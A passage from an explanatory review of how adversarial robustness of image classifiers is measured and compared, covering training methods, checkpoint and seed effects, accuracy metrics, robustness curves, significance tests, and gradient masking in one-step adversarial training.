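$$R(x) \approx \frac{Z(x)_y - Z(x)_c}{\|\nabla_x Z(x)_y - \nabla_x Z(x)_c\|_1}.$$

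Here $y$ is the true class and $c$ is its closest rival. The numerator is the true class's lead over $c$, and the denominator is the rate at which an attacker limited by the $\ell_\infty$ norm can reduce that lead. The complex method, DyART, differs by starting with a period of ordinary training, penalising the smallest distances most heavily and searching for the boundary with an iterative attack called FAB. It also computes more accurately how the distance changes with the network's weights.

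Brooks and colleagues trained a VGG-16 network on CIFAR-10 with the simple method and then added parts of DyART. They tested every version at 8/255 with APGD-CE, an improved form of PGD included in AutoAttack, and with the full AutoAttack. The table lists the versions they selected for robustness.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under APGD-CE | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
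| Ordinary | 89.24% | 0% | 0% |
| Simple method | 87.35% | 14.29% | 0% |
| Simple, after a period of ordinary training | 86.44% | 27.64% | 0% |
| The same, with a strongly weighted exponential penalty | 83.60% | 49.26% | 0.13% |
| Simple, with FAB distances | 85.24% | 5.40% | 0% |
| DyART | 72.81% | 33.52% | 33.24% |

Under APGD-CE alone, the best simple version is almost 16 percentage points more accurate than DyART. Under AutoAttack, the simple version's accuracy is only 0.13%, and only DyART has any real robustness. Brooks and colleagues concluded that the initial period of ordinary training and the exponential penalty improve robustness. The AutoAttack results don't support this, because both changes raised accuracy under one attack but left the networks almost as vulnerable as before.

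The study attributes DyART's success to its more accurate weight gradients. This is plausible, but the study did not test the simple method with only those gradients added. It also included no network with plain adversarial training, so it does not show whether DyART's 33.24% is good for a VGG-16.

### Network size and training data

RobustBench lists DyART at 63.89%, almost twice the score that Brooks and colleagues measured. The listed network is larger, a WideResNet-28-10, and its developers also used ten million synthetic images and averaged the weights over the course of training. Brooks and colleagues left out the synthetic images and weight averaging to isolate the effect of the loss function.

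Three other rows of the leaderboard show the effect of size. Gowal and colleagues (2021) used 100 million synthetic images for each of the following networks:

| Architecture | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | 87.35% | 58.50% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 87.50% | 63.38% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 88.74% | 66.10% |

The largest network scores 7.6 points higher than the smallest with the same kind of training. A new method tested on a WideResNet-70-16 could therefore beat an older one tested on a ResNet-18 only because its network is larger.

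Extra data has an effect of similar size. In 2020, Gowal and colleagues trained a WideResNet-70-16 that reached 57.14% without extra data and 65.87% with it. Wu, Song and colleagues found a larger effect in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, where they trained a vision transformer on different mixtures of real CIFAR-10 pictures and pictures from a diffusion model, an image generator that learns by removing noise. Accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack rose from 56.85% with only real pictures to 73.77% with 90% generated pictures. Transformers overfit easily on small datasets, so a convolutional network would probably gain less.

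Longer training also helps. Wu and colleagues' larger transformer reached 72.17% under AutoAttack after 2,000 epochs and 74.97% after 10,000. RobustBench does not include this model, but the 74.97%, published in 2025, is higher than the best known robust accuracy of any network listed there. Only MeanSparse scored higher under AutoAttack, at 75.28%, and the adapted attack later lowered that figure. The leaderboard's top entry is still Bartoldson and colleagues' network at 73.71%.

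That is almost 30 points above Mądry and colleagues' 44.04%, but it does not mean that the training method improved by 30 points. Bartoldson and colleagues used a WideResNet-94-16 and 300 million synthetic images, as well as a different loss function and weight averaging. To estimate the separate effects of size and data, they trained WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million images and fitted a formula for the loss under attack:

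$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E.$$

$N$ is the number of weights, $D$ is the number of training images, and the other symbols are fitted constants. The first term shrinks as the network grows, the second shrinks as the training set grows, and $E$ remains no matter how large both get. Better synthetic images change $B$ and $E$.

This formula predicts that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%. In a small experiment, people's estimated accuracy on the attacked pictures was also only about 90%, because some of the changes make a picture stop looking like its label. A budget of 8/255 therefore does not always preserve the true class, so 90% may be a better reference point than 100%.

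A larger network is not always the better use of computation. Bartoldson and colleagues beat the previous best model by about one point with a network a third of its size and the same amount of training computation. A fair comparison should therefore state each network's architecture, its training data and the amount of computation used to train it.

### Choosing the checkpoint

Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training and must decide which one to evaluate. The last checkpoint is often not the best, because in adversarial training, robust accuracy on test pictures can fall while the training loss is still improving and clean accuracy stays level. Rice, Wong and Kolter described this as robust overfitting in 2020. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) call large amounts of synthetic data arguably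 the most effective remedy so far.

Robust overfitting can make a new method look better than it is. If the developer picks the best checkpoint for the new method and the last one for plain adversarial training, some of the difference comes from the choice of checkpoint. Rice and colleagues trained a network by plain adversarial training with early stopping, and its accuracy under AutoAttack is 53.42%, nine points higher than that of Mądry and colleagues' model. Rice and colleagues' network is also twice as wide, so the two figures do not show how much early stopping contributed.

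Picking the checkpoint that scores best on the test pictures introduces a further bias. Suppose 200 checkpoints all have a true robust accuracy of 50%, and the developer tests each on 1,000 pictures. Each measurement has a standard error of about 1.6 points. If the errors were independent, the highest of the 200 results would be about 54% by chance. With 10,000 pictures it would still be about 51.4%. Real checkpoints share test pictures and resemble their neighbours, so the bias is smaller, but it always favours the method with more checkpoints or settings to choose from.

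The remedy is to choose the checkpoint using separate validation pictures, attacked afresh at each checkpoint. Clean accuracy is not a substitute. Goodfellow and colleagues found that clean validation error had almost flattened while adversarial validation error was still changing, so they used the adversarial error to decide when to stop. Brooks and colleagues also chose checkpoints on attacked validation pictures. Wu and colleagues took the last checkpoint, which avoids selection bias and is less risky with as much synthetic data as they used.

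Selecting a checkpoint by clean accuracy can even lead to the wrong choice. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) trained a CIFAR-10 network on FGSM examples, and its accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch. During this collapse, clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%, and accuracy under a three-step PGD attack with small steps rose to 86%. A developer using either of those measures would have chosen the collapsed network.

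### Variation between training runs

Two networks with the same architecture, data and training method still differ, because the random seed determines their starting weights and the order of the training images. The size of this variation depends on the method. *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (2023) reports that five runs of plain adversarial training with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 averaged 52.6% robust accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.18 points. The paper's new method averaged 54.91%, so seed variation cannot plausibly explain the gain. In *Robustifying $\ell_\infty$ Adversarial Training to the Union of Perturbation Models* (2021), most standard deviations over four runs were around 0.5 points.

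If each method's results have a standard deviation of $s$ across training runs and the developer trains $n$ networks with each method, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of $s\sqrt{2/n}$. For $s = 0.5$ points, this is 0.71 points with one run of each method and 0.35 points with four. A one-point gain from single runs could easily be chance. The models ranked 63 to 66 on RobustBench score between 53.34% and 53.57%, so their order is weak evidence of which training method is better.

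Croce and colleagues ran AutoAttack with four seeds on each of four trained models, and each model's results were very similar across seeds. This shows that the measurement is stable, but it does not measure variation between training runs, so a newly trained network might still score differently.

An average can also hide two separate outcomes. Without a safeguard that resets the weights, Pan's fast training method collapsed in half of its CIFAR-10 runs. A single run therefore had an even chance of producing a robust network or a useless one, and the average of many runs would describe neither. The report should give the number of failed runs alongside the mean and standard deviation.

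Robustness varied most among Le and Cao's ten undefended MNIST networks. Their clean accuracies had a standard deviation of only 0.057 points, but at a perturbation budget of 0.007, the share of digits proved robust had a standard deviation of 28.9 points. Similar clean accuracy therefore does not guarantee similar robustness. The proofs covered 100 digits and networks without adversarial training, so these figures do not predict how much retrained networks would vary under attack.

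Le and Cao also object to training several networks and reporting only the most robust, since this amounts to tuning the seed on the test data. To check whether a seed's advantage carries over to other pictures, they split the 100 test pictures into two halves and compared the networks' scores on each. On MNIST, the correlation between the two halves was at least 0.97. On pictures of frost on Mars, it was as low as 0.31, so a network that did well on one half often had no advantage on the other.

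## Which numbers express the vulnerability that remains?

After choosing a fair baseline and attacking both networks, an evaluator must then decide which numbers to report. The usual measures are all calculated from clean accuracy and robust accuracy, but they can rank the same two networks in opposite orders.

### Measures derived from two accuracies

The table applies them to two RobustBench networks: the one by Mądry and colleagues, and the leaderboard's top entry, which Bartoldson and colleagues published in 2024.

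| Measure | How to compute it | Mądry and colleagues | Bartoldson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | | 87.14% | 93.68% |
| Robust accuracy | | 44.04% | 73.71% |
| Robust error | 100% − robust accuracy | 55.96% | 26.29% |
| Gap | clean − robust accuracy | 43.10 points | 19.97 points |
| Attack success rate | gap ÷ clean accuracy | 49.5% | 21.3% |

Mądry and colleagues' network misclassifies 1,286 of the 10,000 test pictures without any attack, and the attack causes another 4,310 errors. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) calls these additional errors the boundary error, because the pictures lie within the perturbation budget of a decision boundary. Robust error is clean error plus boundary error, so boundary error equals the gap between clean and robust accuracy.

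A relative reduction expresses the difference between two networks as a percentage of the first one's value. Between these two networks, robust error falls by 53% and the attack success rate by 57%, while robust accuracy rises by 67%. All three figures describe the same pair of networks, so a relative figure means little unless the report names the measure and gives both original values. A fall in attack success from 2% to 1% is a 50% reduction, but it means the attack succeeds on only one fewer of every 100 correctly classified pictures.

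The attack success rate has more than one definition. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2020) divides by the number of pictures the network originally classified correctly, as the table does. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) divides by all pictures and counts every misclassified one, which makes the rate equal to robust error. By this second definition, Mądry and colleagues' network has an attack success rate of 56.0% instead of 49.5%.

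### When the measures disagree

Suppose model A has 95% clean accuracy and 57% robust accuracy, and model B has 80% and 52%. A is more accurate both with and without an attack, but B looks less vulnerable by attack success rate and by the gap between clean and robust accuracy. Out of 1,000 pictures, A classifies 950 correctly without an attack, and the attack makes it misclassify 380 of these, a success rate of 40%. B classifies 800 correctly, and the attack makes it misclassify 280 of these, a success rate of 35%. The accuracy gap is 38 points for A and 28 for B. If the evaluator instead divides by all 1,000 pictures and counts every one misclassified under attack, including those the model already got wrong, the success rates become 43% for A and 48% for B, and the order reverses.

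B appears to do better because of its errors on clean pictures. An attack cannot cause a new error on a picture that B already misclassifies, so the calculation excludes that picture. In the extreme case, a network that gives every picture the same label has no gap and an attack success rate of 0%.

Robust accuracy is therefore the best single measure for comparing two networks, with clean accuracy reported beside it. The attack success rate measures only how often an attacker succeeds with pictures that the network normally gets right. It matters when the attacker needs just one success. Against Bartoldson and colleagues' network, an attacker who tries ten such pictures, chosen at random, has about a 91% chance of succeeding with at least one ($1 - 0.787^{10}$).

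### Who should accept a loss of clean accuracy?

Whether robustness is worth its cost depends on how often attacks happen. If a share $p$ of all inputs comes from attackers, a network's accuracy in use is

$$(1-p)\,A_{\text{clean}} + p\,A_{\text{rob}}.$$

A robust network that loses $c$ points of clean accuracy and gains $g$ points of robust accuracy is more accurate overall than the ordinary one when $p$, the share of inputs that attackers supply, exceeds $c/(c+g)$. RobustBench's ordinary network has 94.78% clean and 0% robust accuracy. Compared with it, Mądry and colleagues' network loses 7.64 points and gains 44.04, so it is more accurate overall only if attackers supply more than 14.8% of the inputs. For Bartoldson and colleagues' network, the threshold is 1.5%. That threshold rises to 7.3% if the comparison is with the best ordinary model on record, which has 99.5% clean accuracy and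 presumably 0% robust accuracy.

These thresholds assume that all errors are equally harmful. If an error under attack does ten times as much harm as an ordinary one, the threshold for Mądry and colleagues' network falls from 14.8% to 1.7%. Carlini and colleagues likewise argue that any loss of clean accuracy may be unacceptable where attacks are very unlikely and the errors they cause do little harm. A robust network is better suited to filtering malicious files or indecent images, because people have a reason to evade such filters. The formula also assumes that attackers choose pictures at random, whereas real attackers can look for pictures on which the attack works.

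The loss also varies with the task. For networks of the same or similar architecture, *VanillaBench* found an average loss of 3.50 points on CIFAR-10 with an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5, 8.52 points on ImageNet, and 17.47 points on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 loss was 13.96 points where the architectures matched exactly.

One way to compare training methods is to decide in advance how much clean performance they may lose. *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026) did this for networks that find a stored photograph of the place shown in a new one. The score was the percentage of queries for which the top result was correct. With a model called SuperVLAD, plain adversarial training reached a robust score of 56.1, compared with 47.3 for the paper's method. However, the paper's method lost only 4.6 points of clean score at its best checkpoint, while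 plain adversarial training lost 14.3 points before it exceeded that checkpoint's robust score. No checkpoint from plain adversarial training stayed within a five-point loss. A developer who can accept only a five-point loss should therefore choose the paper's method, but a limit of 15 points gives reason to choose plain adversarial training.

Some papers combine clean and robust accuracy into one score. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) reports their ordinary average and another score, NRR, whose values match their harmonic mean. In its test of ReBAT, an adversarial training method, a larger budget during training raised robust accuracy from 50.72% to 50.91% but lowered clean accuracy from 82.09% to 77.57%, and both combined scores fell. Scoring the larger budget lower seems reasonable here, but in general the ordinary average amounts to assuming that half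 of all inputs come from attackers, which few systems face. *VanillaBench* reports the two accuracies separately so that readers can apply their own weights.

### Counting the worst attack for each picture

Robust accuracy depends on how the evaluator combines the results of several attacks. Suppose a network classifies 900 of 1,000 pictures correctly. One attack breaks 300 of them and another also breaks 300, with 100 broken by both. Each attack alone leaves 60% accuracy, so averaging the two results also gives 60%. But an attacker can use whichever attack works on a given picture. Together the attacks break 500 pictures, so the network's robust accuracy is at most 40%.

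Let $s_a(x_i)$ be 1 if the network still classifies picture $x_i$ correctly after attack $a$, and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \min_a s_a(x_i) \;\le\; \min_a \frac{1}{n}\sum_i s_a(x_i).$$

The left side uses the worst attack for each picture. The right side uses the single attack that leaves the network with the lowest overall accuracy, so it misses pictures that only another attack can break. Carlini and colleagues note that the two values are often very close in practice.

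An average over attacks can be much further off. Dong and colleagues ran 11 attacks at 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 network trained with Mądry and colleagues' method. The network's accuracy ranged from 48.3% under an iterative gradient attack to 71.3% under transferred FGSM examples, and averaged 60.8%. Adding more weak attacks would raise this average but could not raise the picture-by-picture count.

The count can also be used to compare networks when each does better against a different attack. Dong and colleagues tested a defence called RSE, which adds random noise inside the network. Under NES, an attack that estimates gradients from the network's outputs, RSE kept 79.7% accuracy and the adversarially trained network kept 65.5%. Under the iterative gradient attack, RSE kept 23.5% and the adversarially trained network kept 48.3%. An attacker with full access can choose the iterative gradient attack,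 so RSE's robust accuracy is at most 23.5%.

### From one budget to a curve

All these numbers refer to one perturbation budget. A minimum-norm attack removes that restriction by searching for the smallest change that makes the network misclassify each picture. Let $d(x_i)$ be the size of the smallest change found, with $d(x_i)=0$ if the network already misclassifies the picture. The accuracy that remains at any budget is then

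$$\rho(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \mathbf{1}\big[d(x_i) > \varepsilon\big].$$

One attack run per picture thus gives the whole curve of accuracy against ε. With a fixed-budget attack such as PGD, the evaluator must repeat the attack at many budgets or search for the smallest successful budget for each picture. Either way, the curve is an upper bound on the network's true accuracy under attack, because a better attack might find a smaller change.

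Two curves can cross. The next table gives made-up distances for ten pictures and two networks, C and D, in levels out of 255.

| Picture | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network C | 0 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 11 | 11 |
| Network D | 0 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 13 | 14 | 14 | 15 | 16 |

Counting the distances above each budget gives the two curves:

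| Budget in levels | 0 | 4 | 8 | 9 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of C | 90% | 90% | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Accuracy of D | 90% | 70% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

At the usual budget of eight levels, C leads by ten points. At nine levels, D leads by ten.

The ranking of real networks can also change with the perturbation budget. In *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) tested four defences on small convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. Plain adversarial training had the lowest robust error at a budget of 1/255 (38%) but the highest at 8/255 (92%). A method that trains against a provable bound on the loss had a robust error of 43% at 1/255 and the lowest of the four, 73%, at 8/255. Risse and colleagues also proved that for any two non-overlapping sets of budgets, there are data and two classifiers for which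 one classifier is more robust at every budget in the first set and the other at every budget in the second.

Their curves for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST also changed slope at about the budget used in training. This may mean training had pushed the decision boundary just past the tested distance.

*Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) had already proposed the curve as a replacement for single-budget measures, and Carlini and colleagues recommended it the same year. But Risse and colleagues found that 12 of 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three major conferences in 2019 and 2020 still reported results at only one budget. A table with several budgets is an alternative that takes less effort. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) gives accuracy at 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8/255 for two versions of a WideResNet-28-10. The version that trained more often on clean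 images leads by 0.37 points without an attack, but trails by 0.49 points at 1/255 and by 1.64 points at 8/255.

Distances also distinguish networks whose accuracy at the usual budget is at or near zero. In Dong and colleagues' tests, accuracy under the iterative gradient attack at 8/255 was 0.0% for an ordinary network and 3.2% for one defended by JPEG compression, which is applied to each picture before classification. The median distances were 0.002 and 0.008, so the attack needed about four times as large a change to fool the defended network. The adversarially trained network had a median of 0.030, or about 7.7/255. Half of the pictures fail at the median distance, so this agrees with the network's 48.3% accuracy at 8/255.

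### *Adversarial Frontiers* and rankings without a fixed budget

In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) built an evaluation around these curves. They collected seven minimum-norm attacks, including a new version of the improved PGD attack from AutoAttack, and added random restarts and targeted runs. For each network and picture, they took the smallest successful change that any attack in the pool found. The curve computed from the sizes of these changes is the attack frontier, the lowest estimate of robustness that the pool can produce.

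To score an attack $a$, they compare the area $S_a$ under its curve with the area $S_*$ under the frontier:

$$\text{AOI}(a) = \frac{A_{\text{clean}}\,\varepsilon_{\min} - S_a}{A_{\text{clean}}\,\varepsilon_{\min} - S_*}.$$

Here $\varepsilon_{\min}$ is the budget at which the frontier reaches zero. The first term is the area a perfectly robust network would have up to that budget, so the Attack Optimality Index (AOI) is the area the attack removes as a share of the area the whole pool removes. An index of 100% means the attack matches the frontier everywhere.

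Running the whole pool takes too much computation for routine use. Scionis and colleagues therefore used a greedy procedure to build smaller ensembles. Starting from an empty ensemble, the procedure repeatedly gave more queries to whichever attack raised the average index most per added query. A query is one forward or backward pass through the network. They saved the ensembles at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per picture.

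The study covered 30 defended networks, 20 for CIFAR-10 and ten for ImageNet, with 1,000 pictures for each network and norm. Scionis and colleagues built the ensembles on 17 networks and tested them on the other 13. The average index differed by less than 0.4 points between the two groups, so the ensembles carried over well to the held-out networks. The test was somewhat easy, though, because nine of those 13 come from the same publication or software library as one of the 17.

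The next table compares the ensembles with AutoAttack on the 13 held-out networks. Each cell gives the number of networks on which the ensemble did at least as well as AutoAttack, at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries. The last column gives AutoAttack's range of queries at its standard budgets.

| Norm | Over the whole curve | At the standard budget | AutoAttack's queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_1$ | 8, 12, 13 | 2, 7, 10 | 219–3,682 |
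| $\ell_2$ | 12, 12, 12 | 13, 13, 13 | 372–7,006 |
| $\ell_\infty$ | 9, 10, 10 | 4, 5, 5 | 192–6,691 |

(The $\ell_1$ norm is the sum of the absolute changes to all pixel values.)

The ensembles did best under $\ell_2$. With 12,000 queries, they measured robust accuracies on average 1.5 points lower than AutoAttack's at the standard budget, and 4.8 points lower for one ImageNet network. But none of the held-out networks had been trained specifically against $\ell_2$ changes. On the four networks in the building group that had been, the two methods differ by at most 0.1 points. The ensembles' advantage under $\ell_2$ therefore seems to apply mainly to networks that were not trained against that norm.

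For the most common test, $\ell_\infty$ at the standard budget, AutoAttack remains the better choice. It found accuracies 0.2 points lower on average, with far fewer queries than the largest ensemble. Scionis and colleagues point out that this comparison favours AutoAttack, which targets one budget, whereas they built their ensembles for the whole curve. The whole-curve comparison also has a weakness, because they had to estimate AutoAttack's curve by drawing straight lines between its results at ten budgets.

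They also ranked the networks themselves. For each picture, the defence frontier takes the largest distance achieved by any network in the pool. The Defense Optimality Index (DOI) divides the area under a network's curve by the area under this frontier. The area under a curve of this kind equals the average distance, so

$$\text{DOI}(f) = \frac{\text{average over pictures of } d(x; f)}{\text{average over pictures of } \max_{g} d(x; g)},$$

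where $g$ runs over all networks in the pool. For networks C and D above, the distances add up to 78 and 90, and the larger distance for each picture adds up to 99. Their indices are 79% and 91%, so D ranks first although C leads at eight levels.

The same reversal occurs at the top of the CIFAR-10 ranking for $\ell_\infty$. A network by Gowal and colleagues has the highest index, 87.7%, ahead of networks by Cui and colleagues (83.8%) and Wang and colleagues (83.7%). But under AutoAttack at 8/255, it scores 66.5%, while the other two each score 67.8%.

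Such changes in ranking were common when Scionis and colleagues varied AutoAttack's budget. On CIFAR-10 under $\ell_2$, 17 of the 20 networks moved by at least five places, and on ImageNet under $\ell_\infty$, all ten moved by at least two. Some movement is inevitable, because the ranking approaches the ranking by clean accuracy as the budget shrinks to zero. Even so, a network's position on a leaderboard with one budget doesn't describe its robustness in general.

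The index avoids choosing one budget by giving equal weight to every budget up to the one at which the last picture fails. Some of these budgets allow changes so large that a picture may no longer show its original class, which Bartoldson and colleagues found can happen even at 8/255. For a developer who expects attacks of a certain size, that part of the curve is more useful. The index values also depend on the pool. Adding a network can raise the defence frontier and lower every other network's score, but it cannot change how those networks rank against each other.

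Scionis and colleagues suggest saving computation by rejecting weak networks early. More queries can only lower a curve, so the evaluator can reject a new network if its curve after 4,000 queries already lies below an established network's curve after 12,000. This works as long as the established network's curve is accurate. A better attack could still lower that curve, and the pool contains only gradient-based attacks, which can fail badly when a network masks its gradients.

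### How much could the choice of pictures matter?

The 1.3-point difference between the networks of Gowal and colleagues and Cui and colleagues at 8/255 comes from only 1,000 pictures. Another 1,000 would give somewhat different accuracies. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) gives the usual approximate 95% confidence interval for an accuracy $A$ measured on $n$ pictures:

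$$A \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{A(1-A)}{n}}.$$

When the share of pictures that survive the attack is near 50%, the interval is about ±3.1 points with 1,000 pictures and ±1 point with 10,000. Halving the width takes four times as many pictures, so an interval of ±0.5 points would need about 38,000, more than CIFAR-10's test set contains. The formula fails at 0%, where it gives a width of zero. If none of 1,000 pictures survives, the true share is below 0.3% with 95% confidence, by an exact calculation.

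A comparison of two networks has more uncertainty if the evaluator treats the two results as independent. Suppose network R keeps 53.0% accuracy on 1,000 pictures and network S keeps 50.0%. The interval for the difference is then about 3.0 ± 4.4 points, which includes zero. But both networks faced the same pictures, and some pictures are hard for any network. A paired comparison removes this shared variation by looking only at pictures on which the networks differ:

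| | S robust | S not robust |
|---|---|---|
| R robust | 470 | 60 |
| R not robust | 30 | 440 |

McNemar's test asks whether 60 and 30 are further apart than chance would explain. If the networks were equally robust, each of the 90 pictures would be as likely to favour one as the other, like 90 tosses of a fair coin. The 910 pictures on which they agree play no part. *BACH* (2018), a competition for classifying breast tissue images, used this form of the test:

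$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|n_{01}-n_{10}|-1)^2}{n_{01}+n_{10}} = \frac{(|60-30|-1)^2}{90} \approx 9.3.$$

The result exceeds 3.841, the threshold for significance at the 5% level, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The paired 95% interval for R's lead is about 1.2 to 4.9 points.

The same two accuracies can lead to a different conclusion. If R alone were robust on 250 pictures and S alone on 220, the accuracies would still be 53.0% for R and 50.0% for S, but $\chi^2$ would be only 1.8. When the networks disagree on few pictures, the evaluator should calculate the coin-toss probability exactly. *Calibrated Tree-Neural Fusion for Fine-Grained Vegetation Community Classification* (2026) uses the exact calculation when there are fewer than 25 disagreements. If the networks disagree on 12 pictures and the same network is right on ten of them, the exact two-sided probability is 3.9%.

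Published accuracies alone are therefore not enough for a paired test. On RobustBench, Bartoldson and colleagues' network leads its MeanSparse version by 73.71% to 73.10%, or 61 of 10,000 pictures. If the two results are treated as independent, the difference is 0.6 ± 1.2 points. But if the networks' results differ on fewer than about 940 pictures, which is plausible because one network is a modification of the other, the lead would be significant under McNemar's test. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a paper on language models, recommends publishing the paired differences and their standard errors alongside the main results. Developers of robust networks could simply publish a list of the test pictures their network still classified correctly under attack.

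The result of a paired test applies only to the two trained networks and doesn't cover variation between training runs.

Neither the confidence interval nor McNemar's test can show that an attack was too weak. Both describe the uncertainty from the choice of pictures, so with a weak attack, more pictures only give a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. One of Brooks and colleagues' networks kept 49.26% accuracy under a single gradient attack. With 10,000 pictures, the 95% interval would run from 48.3% to 50.2%, but the full AutoAttack lowered the accuracy to 0.13%. In a paired test under the gradient attack, this network would have scored better than a truly robust one with 40% accuracy, and the difference would have been highly significant.

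## How can adversarial training hide a weakness instead of removing it?

Retraining can cause gradient masking, which makes a network's gradients less useful to an attacker without removing its adversarial examples. Gradient masking may explain why Brooks and colleagues' network did well under a single gradient attack but failed under AutoAttack.

### A slope that points the wrong way

Suppose a network distinguishes two classes, and an attacker may shift one pixel's value by up to eight levels in either direction. The table gives the loss at six shifts, and the loss is linear between them.

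| Shift in levels | −8 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +4 | +8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 1.50 |

With two classes, a loss above 0.693 means that the true class has a probability below one half, so the network misclassifies the picture. Any upward shift of four to eight levels raises the loss above this threshold.

At the original picture, however, the loss falls as the pixel gets brighter. FGSM therefore darkens the pixel by the full eight levels and ends at a loss of 0.05, which is lower than the starting loss. PGD with steps of two levels does little better from the same starting point. It first darkens the pixel by two levels, but the slope is reversed there, so the next step returns the pixel to its original value, and PGD keeps alternating between the two.

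Starting the attack at a random point can avoid this problem. A run that starts anywhere above +1 follows the slope up to +8, so each run has a 44% chance of success and ten runs would almost certainly find the error. In a real picture, with thousands of pixel values, the share of useful starting points may be far smaller.

### Gradients obscured by design

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference. All nine claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven of them relied on obfuscated gradients, the paper's term for masking that follows from a defence's design. It comes in three kinds:

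- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, for example because the defence includes a step that has no derivative, or because of numerical instability.
- Stochastic gradients vary at random, because the defence randomly alters the picture or the network. A gradient from one random draw is a poor guide to the next.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients come from defences that feed a network's output back in as input many times. The result behaves like an extremely deep network, whose gradient can shrink to almost nothing or grow too large to use.

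Athalye and colleagues built attacks to get round each kind of obfuscated gradient. The attacks broke six of the seven defences completely and the other partly. Without the adversarial training that some of them added, the six kept between 0% and 9% accuracy within the perturbation limits they were designed to withstand.

Of the defences that Athalye and colleagues examined, the two that did not rely on obfuscated gradients were both forms of adversarial training. One was Mądry and colleagues' PGD training, which kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 0.031 (about 8/255). Athalye and colleagues believed its gradients were sound because their attacks succeeded on some images but did not contradict the robustness that Mądry and colleagues had claimed. Gradient masking is a much greater danger when the attack used in training takes only one step.

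### How one-step training disarms its own attack

One-step training replaces the worst permitted change in the training objective with the output of FGSM or a similar attack. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) pointed out that a network can then reach a low training loss in two ways. It can have a low loss everywhere in the permitted region, which is real robustness. Or, because the attack takes its direction from the network being trained, the loss can curve so sharply near each picture that the single step lands somewhere harmless, while the loss stays high elsewhere in the region.

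They found the second outcome in an Inception v3 network that Kurakin and colleagues had trained on ImageNet. The training attack took one step towards the class the network considered least likely, with a budget of 16/256. On an ordinary Inception v3, this step achieved 19% of the loss that an iterative attack could reach, compared with 7% on the retrained network. The retrained network's gradients were larger on average than the ordinary network's, so its loss was not simply flat around the pictures. The table gives both networks' error rates.

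| Attack | Ordinary network | Retrained network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| One step | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| One step, transferred from Inception v4 | 43.8% | 36.3% |
| Two steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |
| Random move, then one step | 80.0% | 64.8% |

Retraining almost solved the problem for the one-step attack, but the network remained much more vulnerable to the attack in the last row. That attack uses half of the budget to move every pixel value randomly up or down, then computes the gradient and takes its step. Like the first attack, it computes only one gradient, but it more than doubles the retrained network's error rate. It also does more damage than two gradient steps, so a random direction was a better first move than the gradient direction.

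Besides teaching the network to recognise one-step examples, training had made the attack itself less effective. Examples made on the adversarially trained network were also weak against other networks, causing an error rate of 31.1% on Inception v4, compared with 39.2% for examples made on the ordinary Inception v3.

Tramèr and colleagues proposed generating some of the adversarial training examples on other, fixed networks, whose gradients the network being trained cannot influence. For a larger network, Inception ResNet v2, this lowered the error rate under the worst transfer attack from 34.5% to 27.0%. It also reduced the masking, which made the network easier to evaluate, but white-box attacks that began with a random step still succeeded about as often as before.

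### Catastrophic overfitting

One-step training needs far less computation than PGD training, so researchers kept trying to make it work. In *Fast Is Better Than Free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) found that one-step training can produce real robustness if each attack starts from a random point in the permitted region. They trained a small residual network on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of up to 8/255 and tested it using 50-step PGD with ten restarts.

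| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original picture, step of 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| The same, with early stopping | 71.14% | 38.86% |
| FGSM from a random point, step of 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| FGSM from a random point, step of 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| FGSM from a random point, step of 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| PGD with seven steps | 82.46% | 50.69% |

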